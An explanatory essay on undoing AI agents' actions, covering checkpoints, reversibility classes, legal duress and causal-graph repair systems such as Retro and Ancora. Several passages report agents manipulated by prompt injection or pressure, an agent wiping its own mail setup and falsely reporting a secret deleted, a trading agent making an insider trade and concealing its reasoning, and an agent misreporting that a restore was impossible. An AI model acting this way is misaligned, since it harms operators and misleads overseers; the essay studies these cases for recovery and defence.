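# Undoing the actions of AI agents: causal graphs, rollback and the limits of recovery

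## What does it mean to undo an AI agent's action?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by calling tools that can change things outside it. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. To send an email or edit a file, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its arguments, such as a recipient and a message. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, executes the request and returns the result as text, and the model then writes its next call. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) use "agent" only for systems of this kind, whose plans run over several steps and leave observable effects such as written files and sent messages, which excludes chatbots that only answer questions.

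Some of these effects turn out to be wrong, because the agent malfunctioned or an outsider hijacked it. Rollback is any procedure that tries to remove the effects of actions already taken. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists rollbacks among the shared systems that widespread use of agents would require, and cites as precedents banks voiding fraudulent transactions and social media companies taking down content. The word covers several different operations, and which ones are available depends on what the action changed.

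### The agent's own state and the state of the world

Zhai and colleagues divide everything an agent affects into two layers. The epistemic state consists of the agent's context (the text the model currently works from), its beliefs and the information it has gathered. The world state consists of the changes the agent has made outside itself. Because the epistemic state is data, an operator can always roll it back by deleting the last part of the transcript, and the model then continues as though it had never read that part. The world state can be only partly restored, and how much depends on the action.

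*Quine* (2026), a design for running agents as operating-system processes, makes nearly the same distinction and gives a reason for reversing the two layers independently. When an agent has tried a bad approach, a rollback should undo the damage but keep what the agent learned. A rollback that can only reverse both layers together forces a choice between losing what the agent learned and leaving the damage in place.

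Tools for restoring an agent's own state already exist. *ChronoMem* (2026) saves a complete snapshot of an agent's long-term memory at every write, and a user can ask in plain language to return to an earlier version. It expressly excludes effects on third-party services.

Restoring the agent's own state also takes more than deleting text. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) lists four places where an agent's state is held: the working context, the session history, the persistent memory and the environment. Removing turns from the prompt does not reverse a file write or an outbound request. It may not even clear the agent's own state, because the server that runs the model caches intermediate results to avoid processing the same text twice. The paper cites an experiment by other researchers on seven families of openly available models, in which cache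 left over from an abandoned attempt changed a decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, although the discarded text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the cache fixed every case, so the fault lies in incomplete deletion. It probably occurs mostly in sessions that keep their cache across the interruption.

Keeping too much of an agent's memory after a rollback can also leave it with false information. If an agent repairs a file, notes that the file is fixed, and then has its work rolled back, the note survives but is no longer true. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) deals with this by carrying reusable knowledge over to the next attempt and reverting claims about the state of the abandoned attempt to the checkpoint.

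A checkpoint is a saved copy of a state to which a system can return. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 agent systems that use them and found that the copies differ a good deal in scope. LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks for building agents, save the conversation and the progress of the workflow but leave files alone. The coding assistant Cline saves the project's files. E2B, a service that runs agents inside isolated virtual computers, saves the whole machine, including its memory and running programs. Mailboxes, payment systems and remote databases stay outside all of these copies. In simplified notation, a rollback therefore produces the combination

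(*S*<sub>old</sub>, *R*, *W*<sub>now</sub>)

where *S*<sub>old</sub> is the state that the checkpoint covered, *R* is whatever internal state it did not cover, and *W*<sub>now</sub> is the outside world as it stands at the moment of the rollback. No real history need ever have contained that combination. An agent that returns to a point before a payment has no trace of having paid, while the bank has already moved the money.

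Wu and colleagues tested whether careful timing could close this gap. They built 96 workflows, each with one payment, message or change to a resource, and caused a failure between the outside action and saving the agent's progress. They then resumed each workflow with the framework's own recovery function. When the action came before the save, recovery went wrong in 90 of the 96 workflows, typically by repeating an action that had already happened. When the save came first, recovery went wrong in 93, by skipping an action that had never happened. Reordering the two steps therefore doesn't solve the problem. Because they placed each failure at exactly the vulnerable moment, the figures don't measure the failure rate in ordinary use.

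### Stopping, restoring, compensating and undoing selectively

Stopping an agent prevents its next action but doesn't undo its earlier ones. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) therefore treats rollback as a separate intervention from pausing an agent, modifying its action, escalating to a human or deferring the decision. Rollback is also the most demanding intervention to support, because the system must have saved checkpoints beforehand and have a counteraction ready for each effect that has already occurred.

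Restoration returns the affected thing exactly to its earlier state, and undo procedures can fall short of this in ways that are easy to miss. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) ran undo procedures on small local databases and on Git, the program most software teams use to track versions of their files. Creating a database table with automatic numbering and then deleting it left an empty bookkeeping table behind. Undoing a Git commit (a saved version) made in the middle of a merge brought the files back but lost the markers showing that a merge was under way, so a user who checked only the files would not have noticed the loss.

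Compensation is a further action that offsets an effect without erasing it. Examples include refunding a charge, sending a second email to correct the first, and cancelling a ticket and paying the fee. Harm can still occur before the compensation, and Waghmare and Sufi warn against treating a compensable action as harmless. An effect is irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier state or adequately compensate for the effect.

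All of this assumes that nothing else has changed since the agent's action. Usually, people and programs have made legitimate changes in the meantime, and undoing the action can easily erase them. In one set of tests, Waghmare and Sufi followed an agent's edit to a file with someone else's edit to a separate paragraph. Restoring the saved copy of the whole file removed both edits in all four test files. A three-way merge, which compares the saved original, the agent's version and the current version, removed only the agent's edit in all four. When both edits changed the same line, the merge left the file as it was for a person to resolve. The four files differed only in their characters and line endings, so the tests show that later work can be lost, but not how often this happens.

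The merge is a small case of selective undo, which means reversing chosen actions and their consequences while keeping unrelated work. Finding those consequences requires a dependency graph, a record of actions and data with an arrow from each item to whatever it influenced. A legitimate action that used bad data may also need re-execution, in which the bad data is removed and the action is run again with corrected inputs.

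### Five classes of reversibility

One can often predict, before the agent acts, whether an operator will be able to restore, compensate or do neither. Waghmare and Sufi propose that developers label each tool in advance with one of five classes, and that the label determine how much freedom the agent has.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, since the call leaves outside state unchanged | Reading a database row | Act alone |
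| Restorable | Writing back a recorded earlier state that no outsider has seen replaced | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then notify |
| Compensable | A known further action, at a bounded cost, that reaches an acceptable equivalent | Creating a database table | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort | Changing access rights | Ask every time |
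| Irreversible | No recall or compensation exists | Disclosing confidential content | Never act alone |

In their scheme, exact restoration has three requirements. Someone must have recorded the prior state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The principal (the actor whose powers are being assessed) must already have the authority to restore that state without another person's help. And no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first requirement without meeting the other two. A call with several effects is classified by its worst effect.

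Zhai and colleagues instead divide actions into four classes: idempotent actions, which in their usage have no external effects; reversible actions, which have an exact inverse; compensable actions; and irreversible actions.

The two schemes classify email differently. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the agent can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi count any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can later delete the stored message. How well a correction works depends largely on what was wrong with the email. It can repair a wrong meeting time fairly well, but it can't undo the disclosure of a trade secret that the recipient has read.

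A label also depends on circumstances that the tool's name does not reveal. The general tool for writing to a database is labeled "irreversible" because each change takes effect at once, so a later cancel command has no effect. But when the testers had saved the old values beforehand, they could restore the row.

The classes are useful as a vocabulary, but the label on any particular tool needs checking against the environment where the tool runs. The registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and all its entries are still drafts. Sufi, the second author, reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them. Only 75 ratings matched the registry, while 67 were more severe. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry labels restorable, but Sufi used that label only twice. Some of the gap reflects different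 assumptions about who might have observed the change and who could reverse it, which are two of the three requirements. The review was also hardly independent, because Sufi approved an AI system's proposals in batches for 139 of the ratings.

### How much existing work includes rollback

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works bearing on agents that carry memory, permissions and unfinished business from one session to the next. They report a rollback mechanism in 27, about 6 per cent. By comparison, 269 works deal with retrieving stored information. The survey separates three operations that share the name:

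- Internal-state rollback reverts something in the agent's own store, such as a remembered fact.
- Workflow rollback compensates for a task that the agent has only partly carried out.
- External-effect rollback undoes an effect already committed in the world, such as a payment.

The figure of 27 is the total for all of these. The survey doesn't count them separately, but it describes rollback of external effects as rarer than the total suggests.

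The count should be treated with some caution. Coders tagged each work with as many stages of an agent's handling of state as seemed to fit, and 27 works received the rollback tag. The tag means that a work "exercises" that stage, which is a looser standard than having a working undo function. The 435 works also include benchmarks, other surveys and some older cognitive science, which would not be expected to have such a function. When a second coder relabelled 236 of the works blind, the two agreed on rollback for 11 of the 19 works that either had marked. Ding and colleagues call 27 an estimate with a margin of several works. Their collection stops in June 2026, before *ChronoMem* and much else appeared.

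However, they searched specifically for work on rollback and recovery, which should have raised the number. Any reasonable recount would still leave a large gap between 27 and 269. They also found no work that reported how often recovery succeeded after stored state was corrupted, or what resources it required.

### An office agent and a forged note

In practice, the different kinds of effect are mixed together, as an invented example shows. A company uses an agent to handle invoices from two suppliers, S and T. An outsider has slipped a forged note in among the genuine papers. Security researchers call it prompt injection when someone plants text in material an agent reads to make it follow their instructions. The following events then happen.

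1. The agent reads genuine invoices from S and T, and the forged note, which tells it to change S's bank account and to send S's contract to an outsider.
2. It changes S's account in the company's records.
3. It renames some old reports, as its user had asked.
4. It pays S 4,000 at the false account.
5. It pays T 1,500 correctly.
6. It emails S's contract to the outsider.
7. It writes a summary of the payments, with a total of 5,500.
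8. An accountant adds a note to the summary.

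## Which actions count as coerced or unethical, and who may reverse them?

In the invoice example, the forged note led the agent to change S's account, pay 4,000 to the false account and email S's contract to an outsider. All three actions were coerced, meaning the agent took them because someone without authority manipulated or pressured it. An unethical action violates a stated moral or legal norm, whoever ordered it. An action can be both, as the leak of the contract probably was, or only one. If a forged note tricked the agent into paying a bill the company really owed, the payment would be coerced but not unethical. If a director with full authority ordered the agent to falsify the payment summary, doing so would only be unethical.

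### Ways of coercing an agent

An attacker using prompt injection doesn't need to steal a password or get anyone to click on a link, as Khanna points out in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, because a sentence that the agent reads can be enough. The planted text may also come from another agent. A seller's agent could jailbreak a buyer's agent during a negotiation by wording its messages so that the buyer's agent drops the restrictions its developer or operator has set.

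Sometimes an agent acts improperly because a person without authority asked it to. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) tested four language models as evaluators of job applicants, using 56 résumés. When an unauthorised user asked for a candidate to be shortlisted, and the prompt didn't show where the request came from, the models complied 65 per cent of the time. Half of the résumés had all the required qualifications, so some of those candidates may have deserved a place anyway. In a second experiment, the models were much more likely to comply when the request carried a valid authorisation code, which suggests that they can take authority into account when the prompt contains evidence of it.

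Other attackers lie about who they are. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026) describes models that correctly answered that they could not verify a user's claim to be their developer. When the user asked them to devise a way of checking, some went on to treat the claim as proven. But one model that had accepted the false identity refused to hand over access keys and internal network addresses. Believing a lie therefore does not amount to a coerced action unless the lie also causes the model to act.

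Threats and false emergencies work on agents too. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave twenty AI researchers two weeks to probe agents that had working email accounts, file storage and a chat server. One researcher, who was not the agent's owner, complained to an agent about lost emails, rejected every fix it suggested and accused it of a breach of privacy. After the agent apologised, the researcher said that time was running out and asked for a list of recent emails. The agent returned 124 records, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and on request supplied the text of nine unrelated emails. Another agent refused to give out a Social Security number from an email but disclosed it when a researcher asked for the whole email. The study was designed to show that such failures can happen, and it does not estimate how often they do.

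### Errors, overreach and orders from above

The same bad outcome can have quite different origins. Suppose that S's 4,000 ends up in the wrong account.

| Why the money went astray | Kind of action | What would establish this |
|---|---|---|
| A forged note gave a false account number | Coerced | A record of where the number came from, and a list of who may change accounts |
| The agent misread a digit on a genuine invoice | Honest error | The invoice and the tool call, side by side |
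| The agent skipped a required check to meet a deadline | Overreach | The instructions the agent had received |
| The finance director had the money sent to a relative | Unethical, on the orders of someone with authority over the agent | A norm against self-dealing, and someone entitled to apply it |

Overreach means the agent exceeded its authority without an outsider's help. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) starts from the legal idea of an agent as someone who acts on another person's behalf and under that person's control. On this view, going beyond the agreed scope damages trust even if it causes no other harm. An AI agent's authority is often defined in a sentence or two of ordinary language, so people may reasonably disagree about whether the agent exceeded it.

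Such violations seem to depend a good deal on the situation. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) gave agents realistic tasks in which breaking a stated policy would help them succeed. They seldom broke it, and making the shortcut more useful increased violations more than raising the stakes of the task did. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) examines a case that is harder to classify, in which the user has no bad intentions but the task is urgent and the agent lacks the resources to finish it safely. This is overreach because nobody is manipulating the agent, but it would be coercion if someone had invented the deadline to get the agent to drop its safety rules. The agent's transcript might look the same either way, and only outside evidence about the deadline could distinguish the two.

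Pressure can also come from a person who does have authority. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn ran GPT-4, now an old model, as a stock-trading agent. Under pressure from its manager to perform, the agent made an illegal insider trade and hid its reasoning when it reported back. The paper places its own findings in the same category, since agents under pressure to complete a task found ways around the rules. The manager was entitled to instruct the trading agent, so a case for reversing the trade has to rest on the law against insider trading rather than on coercion.

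### A fact about origin and a verdict on conduct

Whether an action was coerced depends mainly on its origin, which records can help to establish. In the invoice example, an investigator might find in the logs that the new account number first appeared in the forged note, and that nobody authorised to change accounts had sent it. That would be strong evidence of coercion, although methods for tracing influence make mistakes. The company must also have decided beforehand who may instruct the agent about what. Otherwise, an investigator can establish who caused the action but not whether that person had the authority to do so.

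Judging an action unethical requires a norm and someone to apply it. Suppose the director tells the agent to pay T two months late to help the company's cash flow. The logs will show who gave the order and what the agent did, but not whether the delay was unethical or ordinary business.

No tested system appears to start a rollback because a person or program has judged an action unethical. Existing designs have narrower triggers. *Parallax* (2026) would reverse an action that turns out to have violated a security constraint. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, describes recovery as beginning when monitoring, containment or a user's challenge reveals an unsafe or unauthorised state. The rollback tool in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* is for work that has stalled or rests on a mistaken assumption. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production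 AI Agents* treats rollback as one possible response to a policy decision, so an organisation could in principle write an ethical norm into its policy. But a person would have to settle the ethical question when writing the rule, and the system would only check whether an action matched it.

### Rollback as shared infrastructure

An action is harder to reverse when it involved another organisation. *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, by Alan Chan and seven co-authors, proposes a shared rollback system that would include a mechanism for reversing actions and an interface for requesting reversals. If a malicious message were spreading from agent to agent, the channel's administrators could also use the system to withdraw it before more agents read it.

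Chan and colleagues give the example of a conditional trade. Two users let their agents do business on the understanding that the deal will be reversed if an independent third party, which could be an automatic monitoring system, finds that one agent jailbroke the other. Some people who would otherwise refuse to deal with a stranger's agent might accept these terms. Chan and colleagues do not say when a decision ought to be undone, only that a rollback mechanism makes undoing it possible.

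Merchants may well resist reversals, because a sale that can later be reversed is worth less to them and demand is harder to predict when the rate of reversals varies a lot. Examining the requests also takes human or AI labour. If the benefits still outweigh these drawbacks, Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could intervene, as the United States did when it gave consumers a legal right to dispute fraudulent credit card charges.

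A second problem is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost of an accident. If actions were easy to reverse, developers would have less reason to build good oversight and users less reason to watch their agents, and whoever ran the rollback service would bear the cost of their failures. The paper proposes insurance, in which users could get rollbacks only if they paid a premium, a deductible (the first part of each loss) or a share of every claim. A deductible addresses the problem fairly directly, because it leaves some of the loss with a person who could have prevented it. But the premium could be hard to set, because one jailbreak might work on thousands of agents built on the same model and lead to thousands of claims at once.

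Chan and colleagues list abuse of rollbacks as an open question. For example, a buyer who regrets a trade could claim that the seller jailbroke the buyer's agent, and could even plant evidence. Linking each agent to a legally identifiable person, which Chan and colleagues propose for other reasons, would at least make repeated false claims easier to notice. *ACRFence* (2026) describes a risk from insiders, in which an employee misuses a rewind feature to obtain actions that nobody approved.

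### How the law treats coerced transactions

Under the legal doctrine of duress, a contract made because of an illegitimate threat is voidable, meaning it stands unless the victim cancels it. Cancelling it, known as rescission, requires each side to return what it received. *Duress Part 4*, from an old treatise on contracts, gives a related rule for a wrongdoer who obtained goods by duress but paid part of their value. The payment does not make the goods his, but he may ask the court to consider it when setting damages.

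This arrangement suits agents rather well, because a company may want to keep the result of a coerced action, such as the payment of a bill it owed. A victim who approves the contract after the pressure has ended loses the right to cancel it. Similarly, the first part of Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* notes that when an agent exceeds its authority, a court might ask whether the customer ratified the purchase afterwards.

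In *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), the UK Supreme Court said that to escape a contract for economic duress, a claimant must show that the pressure was illegitimate, that it caused the agreement, and that there was no reasonable alternative. The airline had pressed a travel agency to give up claims for unpaid commission by threatening to stop supplying it with tickets. The airline was legally entitled to stop, so the court had to decide whether a lawful threat could be illegitimate. It held that such a threat sometimes can be, but ruled against the agency.

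The case complicates the contrast between fact and verdict. The judgment quotes the legal scholar Peter Birks, who wrote that once lawful pressure can count as duress, judges have to decide by "social morality" which pressures are improper. Kostritsky's *Stepping Out of the Morass of Duress Cases* describes a similar divide in academic theories of duress, between those about an overborne will and those that measure a threat against a moral baseline. Defining coercion of an agent as manipulation by someone who lacks authority avoids much of this difficulty, but it excludes bullying by an authorised boss.

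Duress law also assumes that the threat usually comes from the other party to the contract. That fits a seller's agent that jailbreaks a buyer's agent, but many prompt injections come from a third person. Suppose a planted note makes the company's agent order forty laptops from an honest dealer. According to Clark's *Handbook Of The Law Of Contracts*, an older American treatise, duress by a third person does not release the victim if the other party acted in good faith and didn't know about it. Under that rule, the dealer could hold the company to the sale.

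Good faith also protects later buyers. Under the section of New York's commercial code titled *Power to Transfer; Good Faith Purchase of Goods; "Entrusting"*, a person with voidable title can pass good title to someone who buys in good faith and pays for the goods. If the seller's agent had jailbroken the company's agent into selling the seller a van too cheaply, and the seller's rival had then bought the van from the seller without knowing the history, the rival could keep it. Even if a dependency graph traced the van to the rival, the company would have to claim money from the wrongdoer instead.

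The parallel has limits. A forged note deceives rather than threatens, so it is closer to fraud, although Clark also treats a contract obtained by fraud as voidable. The second part of Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) also describes the law on agents' purchasing mistakes as "largely untested". One question it raises is whether any purchase by an agent would be final before its user could check it for errors.

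Credit card disputes show that a reversal scheme can work on a large scale without taking every case to court. The cardholder complains to the card issuer, which can return the money without the merchant's agreement. Many transactions go through the same few institutions, which can hear the complaint and move the money. An agent that acts through email, a supplier's website and a bank transfer has no such common intermediary.

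### Who should decide?

The agent can often reverse an action fastest, because it has the tools and a transcript of what it did. However, it is a poor judge of whether its own actions should be reversed. An attacker who can use a forged note to make it send them money may use another to make it cancel a genuine payment. The agent may also be wrong about what can be recovered. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake* (2026) reports that an agent made by the software company Replit told a user that a restoration was impossible when it wasn't.

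Letting an agent undo authorised work on its own moral judgement would be riskier still. Shapira and colleagues describe a case in which a researcher who did not own the agent gave it a fictional password to keep secret, then asked it to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting emails. After more pressing, and with the researcher's approval, it wiped its own mail setup to protect the secret, and its owner had to reinstall the setup by hand. The agent reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server. In a public post the next day, it presented the episode as proof that it could refuse harmful requests.

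The company's agent might likewise conclude that T mistreats its workers and try to recover the 1,500. The company would then be in default to T because of a judgement that nobody had asked the agent to make. An agent carrying out a fraud may see evidence that no honest employee has seen, which is some reason to let it reverse its actions. But it can refuse to continue and report what it found without reversing anything. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, the agent can only request a rollback and give a concrete reason, and the request cannot directly change the environment. That limit seems sensible for moral objections too, provided the report reaches someone other than the culprit.

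The operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent, is better placed to reverse changes to its own files and records because it has the backups and access rights. It also has a reason to act, because it will often be liable. PYMNTS, a trade publication, reports that under a California law in force since January 2026, defendants can't escape liability by blaming an AI system that they built, altered or used. A tribunal had already rejected a similar defence from Air Canada, whose chatbot misinformed customers about refunds, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin recounts in *Agentic commerce*. But an operator is unlikely to reverse an unethical action that it ordered. Operators also can't retrieve money from someone else's bank account.

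A counterparty, the other side of the transaction, can send the money back. Honest merchants do this every day, and it costs far less than a dispute. But the counterparty usually loses by agreeing, and may be the person who manipulated the agent. It may also want a reversal for its own reasons, such as a change in price since the trade.

When both sides have something to lose, an independent body has the strongest claim to decide. It can hear evidence from both, and a court can also apply a legal norm that neither party chose. But an independent body is slower and more expensive, and it may have little settled law to apply. Vaughn reports in *AAA Warns Existing Law Cannot Handle Agent Commerce* that the American Arbitration Association has warned that existing contract and agency law is poorly equipped for autonomous agents. The association sells dispute resolution, so it has a commercial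 interest in saying this, but Stanford Law School also found the law unsettled. An automatic monitor of the kind that Chan and colleagues mention would be much faster, but whether it should be allowed to reverse trades on its own depends heavily on how often it raises false alarms.

### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose that a company's agents take 10,000 actions and that 10 of them are coerced. A detector catches 93 per cent of the coerced actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the legitimate ones. The figures are invented, but the detector sounds quite good. It will flag

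- 10 × 0.93 = 9.3 coerced actions, and
- 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 legitimate ones.

If the company reverses everything the detector flags, about 9 of its 109 reversals will be justified, or 8.5 per cent. In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are coerced, *c* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of legitimate actions that it wrongly flags, the proportion of justified reversals is

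*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Catching every coerced action would raise the proportion of justified reversals only to 9.1 per cent, because the false alarms come from the much larger group of legitimate actions. For half of the reversals to be justified, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.09 per cent. The proportion also depends on how common attacks are. If 100 of the 10,000 actions were coerced, about 48 per cent of the original detector's reversals would be justified.

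The detector would still be useful, since it leaves a reviewer with 109 actions to examine instead of 10,000. Automatic reversal may be acceptable if a mistake takes only a few seconds to fix, as when the system restores an older version of a private file and can easily put the newer one back. It would work badly for supplier payments, because the company would reverse about eleven legitimate payments for every fraudulent one. That ratio would be hard to calculate for ethical verdicts, because reviewers would first have to agree on which flagged actions were wrong.

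## How does a causal graph show what to undo?

Once someone has decided that an action was wrong, they need to find everything else it affected. In the invoice example, restoring only S's old account number would leave 4,000 with the thief and a misleading payment summary on file. Restoring a backup from before the forged note arrived would remove the summary, but also lose the renamed reports and the record of T's correct payment. For a selective undo, the company needs the dependency graph, which some researchers call a causal or provenance graph.

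### Solving the invoice example

The software around the agent has to record the graph while the agent works. Each action becomes a node, and so does each piece of data that an action reads or writes, such as an invoice or an account number. An arrow runs from data to any action that read it, and from an action to any data it wrote. If the agent relied on a document when choosing an action, an arrow also runs from the document to that action. Two actions aren't connected just because one came after the other. The agent renamed the old reports after it changed S's account, but the renaming used nothing from the change, so no arrow joins them.

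The arrows that matter here form three chains:

- forged note → step 2 (change S's account) → S's account number → step 4 (pay S) → step 7 (write the summary) → step 8 (accountant's note)
- forged note → step 6 (email the contract)
- T's invoice → step 5 (pay T) → step 7

An investigator marks the bad actions, in this case steps 2 and 6, and a program follows the arrows forward from them. If *V* is the set of nodes and *B* is the set of bad actions, the downstream set is

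*D*(*B*) = {*v* in *V* but not in *B* : a path of arrows leads from some *b* in *B* to *v*}.

The program reaches the account number and steps 4, 7 and 8 from step 2. It reaches nothing from step 6, because no later action used the email. Steps 3 and 5 are outside the set and can stay as they are, as long as the graph has no missing or extra arrows.

A downstream item may still be correct. Suppose that in step 2 the agent had also copied the amount owed into S's record, and a later report had taken the figure from there. The report would lie downstream of step 2, but S's genuine invoice gives the same amount, so the figure has independent support and can stay. If *K* is the set of downstream items with such support, the set to repair is

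*A* = *B* ∪ (*D*(*B*) \ *K*),

which means the bad actions together with every downstream item outside *K*. In the example, *K* is empty. The summary has partial support, since T's 1,500 rests on step 5, but its total does not.

Undoing goes against the arrows, so each item is undone before the one it was built on. Re-execution follows the arrows, because if the agent paid S again before anyone had corrected the account number, it would send the thief another 4,000. The order matters only when one change builds on another, so the company can ask its bank to stop the first payment without waiting for anyone to fix the summary.

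| Step | Position in the graph | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the papers | Before the bad actions | Keep, but remove the forged note from the agent's inputs |
| 2. Change S's account | Coerced | Restore the true account number |
| 3. Rename reports | Unconnected | Keep |
| 4. Pay S 4,000 | Downstream of 2 | Recover the money if possible, then pay the true account |
| 5. Pay T 1,500 | Unconnected | Keep |
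| 6. Email the contract | Coerced | Warn S, since nobody can make the outsider forget it |
| 7. Write the summary | Downstream of 4 and 5 | Recalculate |
| 8. Add a note | Downstream of 7 | Return it to the accountant with the new summary |

Step 4 had a legitimate aim and one corrupted input. The company did owe S 4,000, so undoing the payment alone would leave the bill unpaid. The summary should read 1,500 after the payment is undone and 5,500 after the agent pays S at the true account. Because the total was also 5,500 before the repair, anyone who checked only the total would miss both the theft and the repair. If the bank can't recover the first 4,000, the company has to record that loss separately.

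A program can't rerun the judgement behind the accountant's note, but it can show the accountant the new summary and ask whether the note still applies.

### Retro: repairing a hacked computer

Most of this method comes from research on computer break-ins. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, a system that repairs a Linux computer after an attack while keeping its users' legitimate work. *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history* (Kim, 2014) describes it more fully. Retro records an "action history graph" that links running programs to the files and other data they read or write. It also takes regular checkpoints of the files.

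In Kim's main example, an attacker called Eve adds an account for herself to the file that lists a computer's users. An administrator later adds an account for Alice, and Alice logs in. Restoring the old file would delete Alice's account along with Eve's. Retro instead works as follows.

1. It replaces Eve's write with a harmless one that writes zero bytes.
2. It rolls the file back to a checkpoint from before the attack.
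3. It repeats the later writes to the file in their original order, so that Alice's account goes into a clean copy.
4. It checks every action that had read the file. If the action's input is now different, Retro runs the action again and follows its outputs in the same way. If the input is the same, Retro skips it.

The test in the last step, called a predicate, stops a repair from spreading to everything downstream, because Retro follows an arrow further only when something has changed along it. This matters for an agent that moves money. Suppose the company keeps all its suppliers' account numbers in one file. Step 2 changed that file and step 5 read it, so an arrow would connect the coerced change to T's payment. A predicate would show that T's line was the same before and after the repair, so the agent would not pay T twice.

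Predicates work better with refinement, which means recording the same object or program at several levels of detail. For example, Retro can treat a folder as a set of separate entries, or a program as a series of function calls. When Alice logs in, the login program calls a function that searches the whole user file and returns her entry. After the repair, Retro reruns only that function. The function returns the same entry as before, so Retro doesn't need to rerun the rest of her session, which it couldn't do without Alice's computer at the other end of the connection.

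Re-execution can also cause unwanted changes. With Eve's account gone, the program that adds users would have given Alice a different user ID, which would have forced Retro to rerun her entire session. Kim fixed this by making Retro try the original ID first.

The researchers tested Retro on ten attacks. Intruders had carried out two of them on a computer set up as bait, the researchers had designed two to be especially hard, and six came from tests of an older recovery system, Taser. Kim reports that Retro repaired all ten without missing any of the attacks' effects or removing legitimate work. None of Taser's four settings correctly handled more than three of the six attacks from its own tests.

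According to the tables in Kim's thesis, five of the ten repairs needed no help from a user, although the thesis's summary gives the number as six. In three others, the user only had to confirm that Retro did not need to repeat a login. In the ninth, which involved a wrongly installed browser plug-in, Retro prompted the user to redo some web browsing, and the user declined because nothing worth keeping depended on it. The tenth was the hardest because the attacker had replaced the login program, so every later login depended on the attack. Retro prompted the administrator to redo the sessions by hand, which Kim concedes would be impractical on a real system.

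In the same attack, which replaced the login program, Retro had to repair 530 programs and 303 files with or without predicates. Predicates did help when an intruder had only changed the administrator's password, cutting the repair from 430 programs and 274 files to 1 program and 4 files.

Recording slowed a conference's paper-submission site by 35 per cent and produced 4 GB of logs a day. A spare processor core removed nearly all of the slowdown. In the most demanding tests, the slowdown reached 127 per cent and the logs 150 GB a day. Storage limits how far back a repair can go, because Retro can't undo an intrusion after deleting the logs from that time. Repair can be quick. A small test attack took 0.3 seconds to repair on its own and 4.7 seconds when the log was 10,000 times as large.

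Retro needs someone to find where the attack began, and it relies on the attacker not having tampered with the core of the operating system or the logs. Kim also says that the approach suits systems whose actions give the same result when repeated. Ordinary programs usually behave this way, but a language model may write a different tool call the second time, so an agent's re-executed step needs checking, unlike a re-executed file write.

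### Ancora: separating the users of a busy website

On a website with many simultaneous users, a graph of the whole system mixes different users' actions together, because the same programs and database connections serve everybody. *ANCORA* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits the log by request before building any graph. It inserts a marker with an identification number wherever the server starts or resumes work on a web request. It can then pick out the operations that belong to one malicious request and graph the programs that request started and the files they changed.

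Databases need another technique, because a website reuses a small pool of connections for all its users. But each request has sole use of its connection while the site is handling it, so Ancora looks up which connection the malicious request used and when. It attributes to the attack all database changes made over that connection during that time. It then restores the database from a clean copy and replays all the other logged changes in order.

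Peng and colleagues tested Ancora on ten web applications with attacks based on 20 known vulnerabilities, and with up to 150 users at once. They counted a recovery as accurate only if it covered exactly the right operations, and Ancora was accurate 99.9 per cent of the time. The accuracy of Sanare, an earlier system that learns statistical links between requests and changes, fell from 74 to 24 per cent on databases as the number of users rose from 1 to 150. In one trial, an attack made two database changes and planted one file amid 5,398 database writes and 2,128 file operations. Ancora identified exactly those three changes, while Sanare also flagged 13 legitimate database writes and missed the planted file.

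In the worst case Ancora raised response times by 19.8 per cent. It stored about 580 KB for each request on average, which would add up quickly on a popular site. Recovery from 1,000 database operations took 9 seconds on average and 46 seconds for the slowest application.

Ancora seems to do less than Retro in one respect. It replays legitimate database changes exactly as logged, without rerunning the application. If a legitimate request had read tampered data and stored a result based on it, the replay would apparently store the same wrong result. In the invoice example, Ancora might remove the change to S's account and then restore a payment record with the thief's number. The accuracy score would not reflect this error, because it measures only whether Ancora matched operations to the right request.

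### Repairing an agent's memory

*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the graph method to agents that keep memories between sessions. A false memory can lead to a false claim, a wrong tool call and a wrong answer, and the agent may then save a new memory based on that answer. The paper's five-stage method, dependency-guided rollback repair, starts after someone has identified the faulty memories.

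1. It builds a graph of user inputs, memories and the agent's steps, using records that the agent's software made at the time.
2. It collects everything that the faulty memories may have influenced, ignoring arrows that show only that one step came after another.
3. It spares items with independent support.
4. It plans the repair. The faulty memories go, the remaining affected steps become invalid, and the planner selects those that bear on the final answer.
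5. It replays the selected steps in their original order with the cleaned memory, and writes a new answer.
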